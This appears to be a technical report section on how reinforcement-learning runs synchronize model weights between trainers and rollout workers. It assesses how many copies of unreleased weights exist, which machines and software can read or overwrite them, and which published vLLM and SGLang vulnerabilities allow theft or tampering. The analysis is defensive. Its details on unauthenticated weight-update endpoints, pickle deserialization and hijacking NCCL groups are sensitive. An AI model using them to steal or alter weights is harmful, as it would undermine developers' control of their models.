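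Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-DTE*, avoid the copy by running the optimizer backwards. Adam's averages are still in memory after the step, so the trainer can recompute the step *s* it has just taken and recover the old weight:

θ_old = (θ_new + s) / (1 − ηλ)

Here λ is the weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each update. The software recovers the old weights in small groups, compares each group with the new weights, and then discards it. In tests inside one cluster with a 30-billion-parameter model, this and related savings cut peak CPU memory by at least 87%. Because the computer rounds its calculations, a recovered weight may differ slightly from the real one, so the software could in principle miss a change. The workers would then keep an outdated value until that weight changed again.

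For each changed weight, the delta contains a position and a new value. A plain version uses four bytes for the position and two for the value, against two bytes for every weight in a full copy. If a fraction ρ of the weights changed, the delta is smaller than the full copy by a factor of

2 / (6ρ) = 1 / (3ρ)

Hu and colleagues found that 0.62% of the weights changed, which makes a delta in this format 54 times smaller than the full weights. The format saves no space once a third of the weights change.

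Positions take up most of the file, but they compress well. Sorted positions are close together, so the trainer can store each gap between them in two bytes, or often in one. Hu and colleagues calculate that storing gaps and applying ordinary compression to the values would bring the reduction factor to about 100. Ruan and colleagues used shorter codes for the positions to cut the delta for an 8-billion-parameter model from 414 MB to 202 MB.

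Most of these systems send new values rather than the differences between old and new. Overwriting the old values gives the worker exactly the trainer's numbers, whereas repeatedly adding differences could build up rounding errors. Applying the same update twice is also harmless when values are overwritten.

### Publishing a delta and keeping workers in step

Most of these systems send the delta through an object store, which is shared cloud storage such as an Amazon S3 bucket, so the trainer and workers need no direct connection to transfer the weights. The trainer uploads the file and then a marker or message to show that it is complete, so that no worker reads a partial file. Workers download the delta and apply it to the version they already have.

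A worker that has just joined has no weights to apply a delta to. The trainer therefore periodically uploads a full copy of the weights, called an anchor. The new worker downloads the latest anchor and applies every later delta in order. Hugging Face's default is an anchor every 10 transfers, while Miahi and Belilovsky use one every 50. Frequent anchors give new workers fewer deltas to apply, but each anchor takes far longer to upload than a delta.

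Miahi and Belilovsky report that an up-to-date worker takes 3.9 seconds to fetch and apply a delta for a 7-billion-parameter model over a 400-megabit link. A worker that must restart from an anchor and replay nine deltas takes about five minutes.

A delta is correct only when applied to the version it was made from. Suppose a worker has version 10, misses the delta for version 11 and applies the one for version 12. It would have the new values from version 12, but still have old values for the weights that changed only in version 11. Its weights would not match any version the trainer produced, but the model would probably still produce plausible answers.

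Peng and colleagues guard against this with a manifest, a small file that the trainer publishes only after all the parts of a delta are in storage. It lists the parts with their lengths and checksums, and records which version the delta follows. Before applying a delta, the inference engine checks that it follows the version the engine already holds. If an update changed no BF16 weights, the trainer publishes no new version, so the version numbers on the two sides cannot diverge. The workers in Ruan and colleagues' system make a similar check.

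Miahi and Belilovsky add a checksum of the complete updated model to each delta, and a worker whose weights don't match the checksum goes back to an anchor. The trainer also signs the list of files, so a storage provider can't alter the files unnoticed.

These arrangements leave a lot of weight data in storage. By default, PULSE keeps the last ten anchors and 100 deltas, or about 151 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Anyone who can read the storage bucket can download ten complete versions of the model and rebuild many more from the deltas.

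### How much deltas save

In a sample set-up from Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, a full checkpoint of a frontier-size model is 1,024 GiB and the average delta is 20.3 GiB, or 1.98% of the full size. Sending deltas reduced traffic between regions by about 94% over 50 steps. The saving is less than 98% because the total includes occasional full checkpoints. Two full checkpoints and 48 deltas would come to about 3,020 GiB, against 51,200 GiB for 50 full checkpoints, which matches the reported 94%.

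| Source | Model | Full copy | Delta | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | Qwen2.5-7B | 14 GB | 108 MB | 130 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 15.6 GB | 202 MB | 77 |
| Hugging Face | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 GB | 20–35 MB | 34–60 |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5 GB, compressed | 2.5–2.9 GB | 16 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 1,342 GB | about 31 GB, uncompressed | 43 |
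| Fireworks AI | Sample set-up | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB | 50 |

Much of the variation in reported savings comes from the settings. Miahi and Belilovsky's deltas were 130 times smaller than a full copy at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, and about 79 times smaller at 3 × 10⁻⁶. Peng and colleagues compare their deltas with already compressed full copies, which makes the saving look smaller. For large models, a factor of about 50 seems a fair expectation, and good compression could double it. A delta of that size could also pass under a cap on outgoing data that would stop a full copy.

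Time savings are smaller than data savings, because the trainer must still build the delta and the workers must load it. Peng and colleagues estimated the total synchronization time for a 30-billion-parameter model between two clusters by adding measured storage transfer times to measured local work. At 1 gigabit per second, a full copy took about 18 minutes, PULSE about two and a half minutes, and their method 71 to 80 seconds. At 10 gigabits per second, their method still took 31 to 34 seconds, more than two-thirds as long as the rest of the training step.

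Peng and colleagues put PULSE at 37 to 41 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model at 1 gigabit per second, much longer than the 3.9 seconds its developers, Miahi and Belilovsky, report for a slightly smaller model on a slower link. The two figures measure different things, because the 3.9 seconds start when the delta is ready to download and exclude the time to build and upload it.

Hu and colleagues tested deltas inside a cluster, on a 106-billion-parameter model with 64 GPUs for training and 64 for rollouts. With RDMA switched off to imitate a poor network, a full broadcast took 45.6 seconds and a delta took 2.26 seconds. They project that on the same network, deltas would cut the transfer time for DeepSeek-V3.1 from nearly five minutes to about 10.5 seconds. To check whether deltas affect learning, they also did a 500-step run on a smaller model. The workers' weights matched those from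 a full transfer bit for bit, and the average reward was the same to four decimal places.

Ruan and colleagues measured whole training runs across real distances. Their system is apparently the one Peng and colleagues call SparrowRL. The trainer sends each delta to one worker per region instead of through a bucket, and that worker passes it on to its neighbours while still receiving it. With the trainer in the United States and the workers in Canada, five steps of an 8-billion-parameter run took 5 minutes 9 seconds with deltas and 15 minutes 48 seconds with full copies. Throughput with deltas was within 9% of what they calculated for a single data centre with an ideal network. When they spread four workers over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland, throughput fell by 14% with deltas and by 83% with full copies.

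### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a large commercial run with this design. Cursor makes an AI code editor. To build its own coding model, Composer 2, it further trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on a large amount of code. It then used RL on software tasks in an environment that imitates a real editor session.

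Cursor split the RL system into separate services for training, test environments, inference and evaluation, which could run in different places and fail independently. The run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Training continued through several partial or complete outages of the inference or environment service.

Cursor ran the trainer itself, while Fireworks ran the inference. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said the company could have built its own inference engine but preferred to have its engineers work on training. He said the run was spread out because very large single clusters are hard to find. Training had to stay in one cluster, but the rollouts could run in smaller ones. Cassano said the run used four clusters in all, far apart.

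After every training step, each training process compared its part of the weights with its previous upload and sent only the changes to a shared S3 bucket. All the processes uploaded at once to use the cluster's full outgoing bandwidth, and in the background so that the trainer never had to wait. Rollout clusters in the United States and Europe each downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights, with the download split among replicas. None of the rollout clusters needed a direct connection to the training cluster.

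Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said in the interview that the run produced a new one-terabyte version of the weights every five to ten minutes. Sending each version in full to a distant cluster would take a constant 13 to 27 gigabits per second. Deltas the size of those in Fireworks' sample set-up would need only 0.3 to 0.6 gigabits per second, which an ordinary link between data centres can handle.

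The sources disagree about how large Composer 2's deltas were. Cursor's report describes them as "a handful of gigabytes", whereas Dzhulgakov said a delta might be about 20 times smaller than the full model, which would be about 50 GB. He was speaking loosely, so the written report is probably the better guide. Fireworks' average of 20.3 GiB lies in between, but the company does not say that it comes from this run. Cursor also used a four-bit number format for much of the model, which should round away even more changes than BF16 does. Hu and colleagues note that Cursor has not fully explained how it encodes the deltas, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

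According to Fireworks, a new version took a few minutes to reach clusters around the world. Workers spent most of that time downloading and decompressing it while still generating with the old weights. The swap in GPU memory took well under a minute. Because coding sessions often lasted longer than the interval between versions, Cursor let workers change weights in the middle of a rollout, so that at least the later part came from a recent version.

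When few customers were using Composer 1.5, the previous model, the set-up also let Cursor move some of the GPUs serving it to rollouts for Composer 2. This uses hardware efficiently, but as a result the machines holding an unreleased model's weights can change from hour to hour and may also serve the public. For evaluations, Cursor sent the weights to another set of inference machines.

Composer 2 shows that the design works for a trillion-parameter model in commercial use. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. Cassano contrasted Cursor's tens of thousands of GPUs with the millions at the big laboratories, which have less need to collect spare capacity from around the world. They also have more to lose if their weights leak, since Cursor built its model from one that anyone can download.

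### Training without a shared cluster

Hugging Face built and tested an open-source version of the same design. The trainer ran on a machine with one GPU, and vLLM ran on a small GPU in a Space, a container that Hugging Face hosts for its users. A second Space, with no GPU, ran the word game Wordle, which the model was learning to play. The three machines shared no private network, and the trainer sent the weights to vLLM through a storage bucket on Hugging Face's website.

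The trainer first uploads a delta while vLLM continues to generate text. It then pauses vLLM and sends it a short message with the names of the bucket and the file. vLLM downloads the file, applies it and resumes. In one example the transfer took 9.4 seconds, but generation stopped for only 1.1 seconds. Over the full run the pauses stayed at around a second, and the model's Wordle scores improved.

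The engine needed only about 30 lines of extra code and a server setting that turns on vLLM's development features. Because vLLM's loading function accepts only complete tensors, the extension on every rollout server keeps a second copy of the whole model in CPU memory, applies the delta there and passes the rebuilt tensors on. This design will need the second copy until vLLM can load deltas directly.

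The models in this demonstration had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Hugging Face had not yet measured the method with a trainer spread over several machines. Its figures for larger models are extrapolations. It expects a delta of about 6 GB for Llama-3.1-405B, which takes up 810 GB. At 1 GB per second, sending the delta would take about 6 seconds, compared with more than 13 minutes for the full model.

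The trainer needs no record of how many inference servers exist or where they are, which Hugging Face presents as an advantage. An operator can add a server in another country without changing the trainer. Unlike NCCL, this method has no fixed group of receivers, so only the storage permissions control who gets the weights. A stolen access token would let someone else's server keep downloading the updated weights from anywhere on the internet.

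## Which machines hold the weights during a run

The Kimi K2 test by Hao and colleagues involved five copies of the weights, judging by the figures they published. It used 48 machines with eight H100s each, 32 for training and 16 for rollouts. The weights take up about 2 TB in BF16 and a replica fills four machines, so the rollout machines held four complete copies. Each synchronization replaced all four, which is why it moved 7.9 TB. The trainers held the fifth copy.

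That fifth copy is the hardest to collect. The trainers split the model into eight pipeline stages of four machines each, and divide the experts of each stage among its 32 GPUs without duplicates. A thief would need data from all 32 training machines to assemble this copy, but from only four rollout machines to assemble a rollout copy.

The way trainers prepare an update can weaken this protection. In the final vLLM design, the experts stay where they are until a rollout worker fetches them. LMSYS divided the model among its trainers in the same way, but it first gathers each stage's complete tensors on every GPU in that stage. An intruder who copied the tensors as they were gathered would need one machine per stage, or eight in all, to get the whole model. An early version by Hao and colleagues rebuilt every tensor on every training GPU, so one machine would have been enough.

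### How the count grows

If *N* machines generate rollouts and each replica needs *m* of them, the number of complete copies in GPU memory is

copies = 1 + N / m

Every new region adds to *N*. Three regions with 16 rollout machines each would hold 12 rollout copies of Kimi K2 instead of four.

Newer hardware lowers *m*. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* describes training GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, on 16 machines with four GB300 GPUs each. Half of the GPUs generated rollouts in groups of eight, which again makes four rollout copies, but each fits on two machines.

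Smaller number formats have the same effect. At four bits per weight, Kimi K2 would take up about 0.5 TB and fit in the 640 GB of GPU memory on a single machine with eight H100s. The 16 rollout machines could then hold 16 copies, each worth stealing. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief would accept four-bit weights, because they still perform decently.

Commercial runs are much larger than these tests. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long run on more than 3,000 GPUs that trained a model for Alibaba's coding product, Qoder. Five GPUs generated rollouts for every one that trained. If each replica took 32 GPUs, as in the Kimi K2 test, the roughly 2,500 rollout GPUs would hold about 78 copies of the weights.

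Many machines in a run don't need the weights. In ROLLART, the test environments run on separate clusters without GPUs, and a serverless platform (one that starts programs on demand) scores the rollouts. These machines exchange text with the rest of the system, and in the published tests no exchange with an environment exceeded 2.7 MB.

### Copies that engineers add on purpose

Some systems keep extra copies of the weights so that GPUs spend less time waiting. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) runs a program called a relay on every rollout machine. The relay keeps the newest weights in the machine's processor memory, and a replica can load them whenever it finishes a batch, without interrupting the trainer. With a 72-billion-parameter model and 128 relays, an update reached the last relay in under 1.6 seconds. Together, those relays would hold about 18 TB of weights, in addition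 to the copies in GPU memory. If a model spans four machines, keeping a complete copy in each machine's relay would let a thief steal the whole model from one machine instead of needing all four.

ROLLART puts an extra copy of the weights between two clusters. The trainer writes new weights once, over a slow link, to the memory of a storage server, and the rollout workers fetch them from there while they keep generating. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this cut the waiting time per update from 157 seconds to 9.6. Compared with a direct NCCL transfer, it made training steps 1.10 to 1.16 times faster. An operator who banned the extra copy would lose that speedup, which seems a modest sacrifice for removing a server that holds the entire model.

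The "engine replica" that LMSYS keeps in the trainers' CPU memory holds only one thirty-second of Kimi K2 at a time for each training GPU, so it is less of a risk than a full copy would be.

Sending deltas also adds copies of the weights. Suppose a Kimi K2 run covered three regions, each replica kept a second copy to apply deltas to, and the storage bucket held ten anchors, the default in PULSE. There would be 36 copies in total: 13 in GPU memory, 12 more on the rollout side, one on the trainers for comparing versions, and ten in storage.

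Protecting a run against crashes creates more copies of the weights. *RobustRL* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) saves the weights to storage after every training step, so that a trainer can restart without throwing away rollouts. In pre-training, developers typically save them every ten or hundred steps. RL steps take minutes or hours, so the few seconds each save takes hardly matter. Unless somebody deletes the old files, a 100-step run leaves 100 complete models in storage.

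Evaluating a model during training can put its weights on a separate group of machines. Miles offers three ways to run these evaluations. It can briefly stop sending new training tasks to the rollout workers and use them for evaluation, which adds no copies of the weights. It can load a saved snapshot onto a dedicated set of GPUs, or pass the snapshot's location to any outside program the user chooses. The last two options don't interrupt training, but they put the weights on machines that the training system may not control.

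Using several versions of the model at once does not by itself add copies. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a long rollout finish on the version that started it while other replicas move to newer ones, so each replica still holds only one version. As the old rollouts finish, the system loads the newest version onto their machines by direct transfer between machines.

### Machines that join and leave

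More machines hold the weights over a whole run than at any one moment, because failed machines are replaced. When a rollout machine fails in Laminar, the system first tries to restart the replica on the same GPUs. If that doesn't work, it replaces the machine, and the new one gets the weights from the main relay or from a saved checkpoint. In RobustRL, the replacement copies them from any rollout machine that is up to date.

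Chen and colleagues cite a rate of 2.2 failures per thousand GPUs per week for inference services. At that rate, 2,500 rollout GPUs would have five or six failures a week. Gao and colleagues saw only one in their week-long run, so the rate varies. Even one failure a week could mean a dozen or more replacements over a run of several months. Somebody has to make sure that each machine removed from the run no longer holds any weights, especially if it goes out for repair.

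RobustRL can also turn a rollout machine into a trainer. When a training machine fails, the system shuts down a rollout replica and moves its machine to the training group within seconds, instead of waiting minutes for a new one. This works only if both kinds of machine have the same hardware and are in the same data centre. Because a rollout machine can become a trainer, an operator cannot justify giving rollout machines weaker protection on the grounds that they never do training.

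### Four measures of exposure

An operator who counts the complete copies of the weights knows how many to track, but learns little about how hard each one is to steal. A second measure is the smallest number of machines from which someone could assemble a complete copy.

Suppose each of the 16 rollout machines in the Kimi K2 test had an independent 1% chance of falling to an intruder. A thief needs all four quarters of the model but can take them from different replicas, because each replica divides the model the same way. The chance of getting a full set is

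(1 − 0.99⁴)⁴ ≈ 0.0000024

or about 2.4 in a million. If four-bit weights let every machine hold a full copy, the chance would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The quarters need not even come from the same update, since about 99% of the weights stay the same from one update to the next.

Real machines are not independent, because they run the same software and have the same administrators. One software flaw or stolen administrator account could let an intruder into all of them. Spreading a model over more machines therefore helps much more against an intruder who has broken into one or two than against one who controls the cluster.

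The third measure is the number of operators and sites with access, which affects the risk from insiders, break-ins and demands from local governments. The fourth is the age of the copy. In the GLM-5.2 run, a training step took about 4.5 minutes and the rollout workers were on average 1.7 steps behind, so their weights were about eight minutes old. A thief would lose almost nothing by taking that version instead of the trainer's, and an intruder who keeps access until the end of the run gets the finished model. Age matters more for an anchor from early in a run, which lacks most of what the model learned later.

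The table gives estimates for a model the size of Kimi K2 in BF16. The first two rows are for 48 machines, and the other two are for 32 trainers and three regions with 16 rollout machines each.

| Layout | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Operators and sites | Age of rollout copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocated | 12 during generation, plus the trainer's | 4 | One operator, one site | Current when a batch starts |
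| Separate pools, one cluster | 5 | 4 with sharded transfer, 1 with broadcast | One operator, one site | Usually one or two updates |
| Several regions, with deltas | 13 in GPU memory, up to 36 in all | None, if a thief can read the storage bucket | One developer, perhaps with cloud providers; four sites | Minutes; anchors can be much older |
| Outsourced rollouts | The same | The same | At least two companies; four sites | The same |

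Colocation keeps the weights on the training machines but creates more copies than separate pools do. All 48 machines generate rollouts, so they form 12 replicas instead of four.

In the multi-region layout, the storage bucket undoes the benefit of spreading each replica over several machines.

Fireworks AI's *Fireworks RL Rollouts* advertises the outsourced layout that Cursor used. Customers reserve capacity and can switch it between rollouts, training and serving their own users. Outsourcing doesn't necessarily add copies of the weights or sites that hold them, but it gives a second company's staff and software access to the weights.

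### RAND's advice to limit copies

RAND wants developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems from SL2 upwards, because many other protections depend on it. At SL2, staff may still make copies for their own work, as long as the developer protects those copies equally well. SL3 is stricter:

- The weights are in a few centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and production.
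- Several people, including a senior executive, approve each act of copying the full weights, for a number of copies fixed in advance.
- At most 20 people are able to make copies.
- Machines that store weights run no less-secure applications and are not shared with other organizations.
- No third-party service has access to the weights.

RAND's approval rule is best read as requiring executives to approve a list of machines and a maximum number of replicas, after which software can refresh those replicas freely. RAND's examples are setting up a new data centre and duplicating a production model, not routine updates. Requiring approval for every copy would make RL impractical, since a run with four replicas and 1,000 updates copies the full model 4,000 times. The Kimi K2 test could have met this standard. A run with a hundred replicas in one well-guarded cluster could also meet it, because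 RAND limits the number of places more than the number of copies.

Runs that add machines automatically fit RAND's advice less well. An operator could approve a pool of spare machines in advance, but a system that takes any free GPU in any region removes the decision that RAND wants people to make.

Outsourced rollouts appear to break RAND's rule on third parties, but RAND is not entirely consistent. Its SL3 rules on suppliers require any provider that could access the weights to match the developer's own security, which implies that some providers are allowed access. Even if they are, a developer that rents rollout capacity would have to check the provider's machines and staff as carefully as its own.

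### Isn't a deployed model just as exposed?

A developer might reply that this matters little, because the finished model will soon run on far more machines to serve customers. Rollout replicas use the same inference engines as those machines, and often the same kinds of GPU, so any developer with a popular product already has to protect many similar copies of the weights.

RAND's scale partly supports this reply. At SL3, production is one of the places where weights are permitted. SL5 requires all copies to be on a completely isolated network, except those in production use, since customers have to reach the model. But an unreleased model has no customers, so the exception would not cover its rollout workers.

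Stealing an unreleased model also gives the thief abilities that nobody outside the company has, possibly before the developer has finished testing how dangerous they are. Anyone can already pay to use a released model, so a thief who steals one mainly escapes the developer's restrictions and fees. RL runs can last for weeks or months, so the weights are exposed to theft well before release, and some models are never released.

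Deployed fleets also grow and shrink with demand, but their machines all load the same finished files, which a security team can approve once. A machine that joins an RL run needs a version of the weights that may be only minutes old, and it gets that version from whichever trainer, relay or neighbour has it.

The reply is most convincing when rollouts run on the developer's own production machines, as some of Cursor's did, because no new site or operator gains access. But the developer must then protect every machine it might borrow to the standard the unreleased model requires, which may be higher than the product needed. The reply is weakest for rented machines that would otherwise never hold any of the developer's models, because the rollouts are the only reason the weights are exposed there.

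### What closed developers have disclosed

Closed developers have disclosed more about the size of their RL runs than about how they arrange the weights. Cursor, unusually, has described its regions and its outside provider. Sheng and colleagues cite xAI as having scaled one RL job to 200,000 GPUs. If five-sixths of those GPUs generated rollouts, as in the Alibaba run, and each replica took 32 GPUs, the job would have held about 5,200 copies of the weights.

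That estimate depends heavily on the size of a replica. Hu and colleagues' DORA tests spread the experts of a 500-billion-parameter model over 128 accelerators, and replicas of that size would lower the estimate for xAI to about 1,300 copies. Estimates of how many copies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold during a run, and whether any are on rented machines, are mostly guesswork, though hundreds or thousands per run seem plausible for developers of that size.

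## Which software can read or replace the weights

Weight synchronization relies on programs that start jobs, pass messages and copy memory between machines. A flaw in one of these programs, or a stolen password for it, may let an intruder reach the weights without taking over a whole machine. Most of these programs do little to check who is connecting, because their developers expect them to run on a private network.

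Some of this software can both read and replace the weights. If someone altered the weights on the rollout workers, the trainer would learn from another model's answers, which could ruin or steer the run. The tampering would last only until the next update if the trainer sends full copies, but it could last much longer with deltas, because a delta overwrites only the weights that training changed. Miahi and Belilovsky's checksum of the complete model would detect the tampering.

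### The programs in the path

| Program | Examples | Access to read the weights | Power to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer framework | Megatron, prime-rl | All of them | On every worker |
| Scheduler | Ray | All of them, by running code on any machine in its cluster | On every worker, in the same way |
| Inference engine | vLLM, SGLang | Its own shards, or everything with broadcast | On its own GPUs |
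| Engine plug-in | TRL's delta loader | Same as the engine | Same as the engine |
| Transfer library | NCCL, NIXL | Any memory that other programs hand to it | Any memory it can write to |
| Metadata service | ModelExpress | None, but it publishes their addresses | Indirect, through false addresses |
| Object-store client | Bucket upload and download tools | Every stored version, with a read token | On every worker, with a write token |
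| Request router | SGLang's router, NVIDIA Dynamo | None | On every worker, if it holds the administrator's key |

Ray, which starts and coordinates programs across a cluster, has the broadest powers after the trainer. Hao and colleagues report that most popular RL frameworks use it, including verl, SkyRL, slime and NeMo RL. According to *Security*, vLLM's guide for operators, anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run any code on any of its machines. vLLM therefore treats the whole cluster as a single trust domain and does not try to protect one part from another. If the trainers and rollout workers share a Ray cluster, an intruder on a worker can probably reach the trainer, however carefully the transfer method divides the weights.

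Running one vLLM engine on several machines under Ray can also spread storage keys, which operators often keep in environment variables. vLLM copies the main process's environment variables to the engine's other processes, except for those on an exclusion list. A weight-bucket key meant only for the main process would then be on every machine running the engine, and an intruder on any of them could use it to download every version of the weights in the bucket.

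Plug-ins run inside the engine and can access everything the engine can. vLLM automatically loads most kinds of installed plug-ins, but it loads those that add web endpoints only when the operator names them. Hao and colleagues designed vLLM's weight transfer so that outside developers could supply their own transfer code, such as Hugging Face's delta loader. An operator who uses such code has to review it as carefully as the engine itself.

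A router's job is only to distribute requests among the workers, but it can hold sensitive information. SGLang's *RL Admin Control*, which documents a related server called SGLang-Omni, describes a router that forwards the administrator's key to the workers behind it. NVIDIA's Dynamo has an endpoint that lists all live vLLM rollout workers with their direct administration addresses. The list helps a trainer find new workers, but it would help an intruder just as much.

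With an object store, security depends largely on who can write to it, and only the trainer needs to. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the set-up command copies the user's access token to the rollout server. If the trainer uploads with the same token, an intruder on that server could publish a false delta to every other worker. Either a read-only token for the workers or a signed list of files like the one in PULSE would prevent this with almost no overhead.

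### What a transfer connection permits

Sharded transfer reduces what each worker normally receives, but it may not limit what a compromised worker can take if workers pull the weights themselves. In Prime Intellect's system, ModelExpress publishes a table with the owner, size and GPU memory address of every piece of every tensor. Workers use the table to read from the trainer's memory, and Prime Intellect describes no rule restricting a worker to its own shards.

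At the speed Prime Intellect measured, the eight network cards of one inference machine could together read the whole model in about 4.4 seconds, not much longer than a normal update. An intruder might therefore need only one of the four inference machines. The reads bypass the trainer's processor, so software there could not easily log or refuse them, although traffic counters on the network might show the extra reads. A trainer could instead put each worker's data in a separate memory region with its own access key, but this would require more memory and bookkeeping.

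In a push design, the trainer controls which weights each worker receives, so a compromised worker gets only its usual shards and has no permission to read the trainer's memory. However, anyone who obtains the workers' memory addresses and keys can overwrite their weights. Push still seems safer for an operator who mainly fears theft, because the trainer already holds everything worth stealing and rollout workers are more exposed to outside requests.

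NCCL has no separate permissions for reading and writing, only membership of a group. To join, a program needs the address and port of a meeting point, the size of the group, and its own rank, which is its number in the group. vLLM also accepts a 128-byte identifier in place of the address and port. vLLM's documentation describes no password or certificate to prove which machine is joining.

The group cannot start until every rank has joined, so an unauthorized process cannot add itself to a full group. It would have to take a real worker's place, and someone would probably notice the missing worker. It could try this each time a group forms. vLLM forms the group once, before training. Together AI's *Backend*, a page about the company's training software, describes dissolving the group after every transfer and forming a new one for the next, so a run with 1,000 updates would form a group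 1,000 times.

The meeting point is usually a TCPStore, a small server in PyTorch that programs use to exchange connection details. By default, it listens on every network interface of its machine, including any that face the public internet. According to vLLM's summary of PyTorch's warnings, PyTorch's distributed features have no authorization, send messages unencrypted, and accept connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers designed them this way deliberately, partly for speed, and intend them only for internal networks.

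In the colocated layout, the inference engine reads new weights directly from the trainer's GPU memory. According to vLLM's *IPC Engine*, each training process first assembles every tensor in full on its own GPU. An attacker who takes over a single GPU's processes can therefore collect the whole model. If the trainer sends the memory references over HTTP, the operator must also enable `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION`. The name refers to a Python data format that has caused many of the published vulnerabilities in this software.

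### Control endpoints

The weights usually travel over NCCL or RDMA, while short HTTP messages control when the engine pauses, loads weights and resumes. vLLM receives these messages on the same server and port as requests for text. An operator can set an API key, but vLLM requires it only for paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. The endpoints that pause the engine, connect it to a trainer and update its weights have other paths, so they work without a key.

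vLLM's documentation is inconsistent about when these endpoints exist at all. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* states that they require the engine's development mode, as do Hao and colleagues. The security guide lists them among the ordinary endpoints and never mentions that condition. An operator should test a server to find out which applies to it.

Besides the weight endpoints, development mode opens one that can run arbitrary methods inside the engine. vLLM's developers call this endpoint "extremely dangerous" and tell operators never to use the mode in production. Yet a team that wants to synchronize weights over HTTP has to turn on development mode, possibly on machines whose weights are more valuable than those of any released product. vLLM can also take the same commands through Ray, with Ray's broad permissions, or through an optional gRPC interface, which has no authentication or encryption.

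Hugging Face's demonstration ran vLLM in development mode on a server that listened on all interfaces, and the published configuration has no API key. Containers often need to listen that way so the hosting platform can forward traffic to them. The Space's access settings would then determine who could reach the endpoint. Because each update message names the bucket and file to load, anyone able to send one could choose the model's weights. This posed little risk for a small public model, but other teams may copy the configuration for a more important one.

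SGLang now restricts access to its weight-update endpoints more tightly by default. According to its guide for RL teams, these endpoints require a separate administrator key, and the server refuses every call to them if the operator hasn't set one. The ordinary API key doesn't work for them. SGLang-Omni still leaves its administration endpoints open by default, to stay compatible with older set-ups.

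Operators also cannot rely on an engine to report correctly which weights it is running. vLLM has an endpoint that changes the version label without changing the weights. After a failed update, the server still reports that it is healthy even though the model is only partly loaded. A checksum of the weights would be much better evidence.

### Published vulnerabilities

The most common serious flaw is unsafe deserialization. To send a Python object over a network, a program turns it into bytes, and the receiver rebuilds it. Python's usual format for this, pickle, can include instructions that run during rebuilding. A server that unpickles data from strangers therefore lets them run code that can access any weights in its memory.

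Weight updates are an obvious place for this flaw, because they consist of large Python objects from another machine. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) describes it in the endpoint through which SGLang accepts tensors, and notes that a working exploit was public. releasealert.dev's *CVE History* lists version 0.5.4 as the first without it. Orca Security later found the same class of flaw in SGLang's multimodal and disaggregation features. (Disaggregation splits one model's work among several servers.)

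In July 2026 CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six more in SGLang. One is in the endpoint that loads new weights from disk, which could fall back to reading older model files unsafely. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026) lists every version up to 0.5.15 as affected. Another is in the code that loads LoRA adapters, where SGLang's filter for dangerous pickles was incomplete.

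Missing authentication, the other main class of flaw, caused the one most relevant to weight containment. According to CERT/CC's notice, which credits Apoorv Dayal with reporting the flaws, SGLang servers without API keys expose two endpoints that let a remote attacker start an NCCL broadcast and receive all the model's weights. The attacker doesn't need to run their own code on the server, because SGLang already has a function for copying weights to another machine. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), again lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected.

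OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) rates the weight-theft flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and its technical impact as partial. The disaggregation flaw scored 9.8. These scores make sense for a company that runs a free model, because the weight-theft flaw gives an attacker no control of the server. For a laboratory with an unreleased model, losing all the weights could be the worst possible outcome, so its security team shouldn't use standard scores to decide what to fix first.

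vLLM has had similar problems. In *PyNcclPipe*, a service for moving cached text data between servers, malicious messages could take control of the machine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that operators had a setting to restrict the service to a private address, but PyTorch's TCPStore listened on all interfaces whatever address they chose. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes another socket that vLLM opened on all interfaces of the main machine in every multi-machine deployment, which exposed the data sent through it. A third record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), concerns code execution in clusters that still use vLLM's old V0 engine.

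| Component | Class | Affected | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, weight updates from tensors | Unsafe deserialization | Before 0.5.4 | 0.5.4 | releasealert.dev |
| SGLang, disaggregation | Unsafe deserialization | 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 | 0.5.10 | releasealert.dev |
| SGLang, weight updates from disk | Unsafe deserialization | Up to 0.5.15 | None by 30 July 2026 | CERT/CC, Enginsight |
| SGLang, outgoing weight broadcast | Missing authentication | Up to 0.5.15 | None by 30 July 2026 | CERT/CC, MITRE |
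| vLLM, multi-machine clusters | Code execution | V0 engine only | V0 off by default since 0.8.0 | OSV |

SGLang's maintainers did not answer the person who reported the 2025 flaw, and CERT/CC's attempts to coordinate with them in 2026 failed. Antiproof, which found three other ways to run code on SGLang servers from version 0.5.5 onwards, also got no reply and published its findings without a patch. However, the maintainers have begun to replace pickle with a safer format. SGLang has more recently reported flaws than vLLM, but this may only reflect where researchers have been looking, so vLLM isn't necessarily safer.

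SGLang's new administrator key should block unauthorized users from the weight-update endpoints. It may not stop the theft that CERT/CC described, because the endpoints on SGLang's published list receive weights or control the engine, and none obviously sends weights out. A separate flaw let the server reveal API keys when the operator had set only the administrator key, so anyone relying on that key needs a version that fixes the leak.

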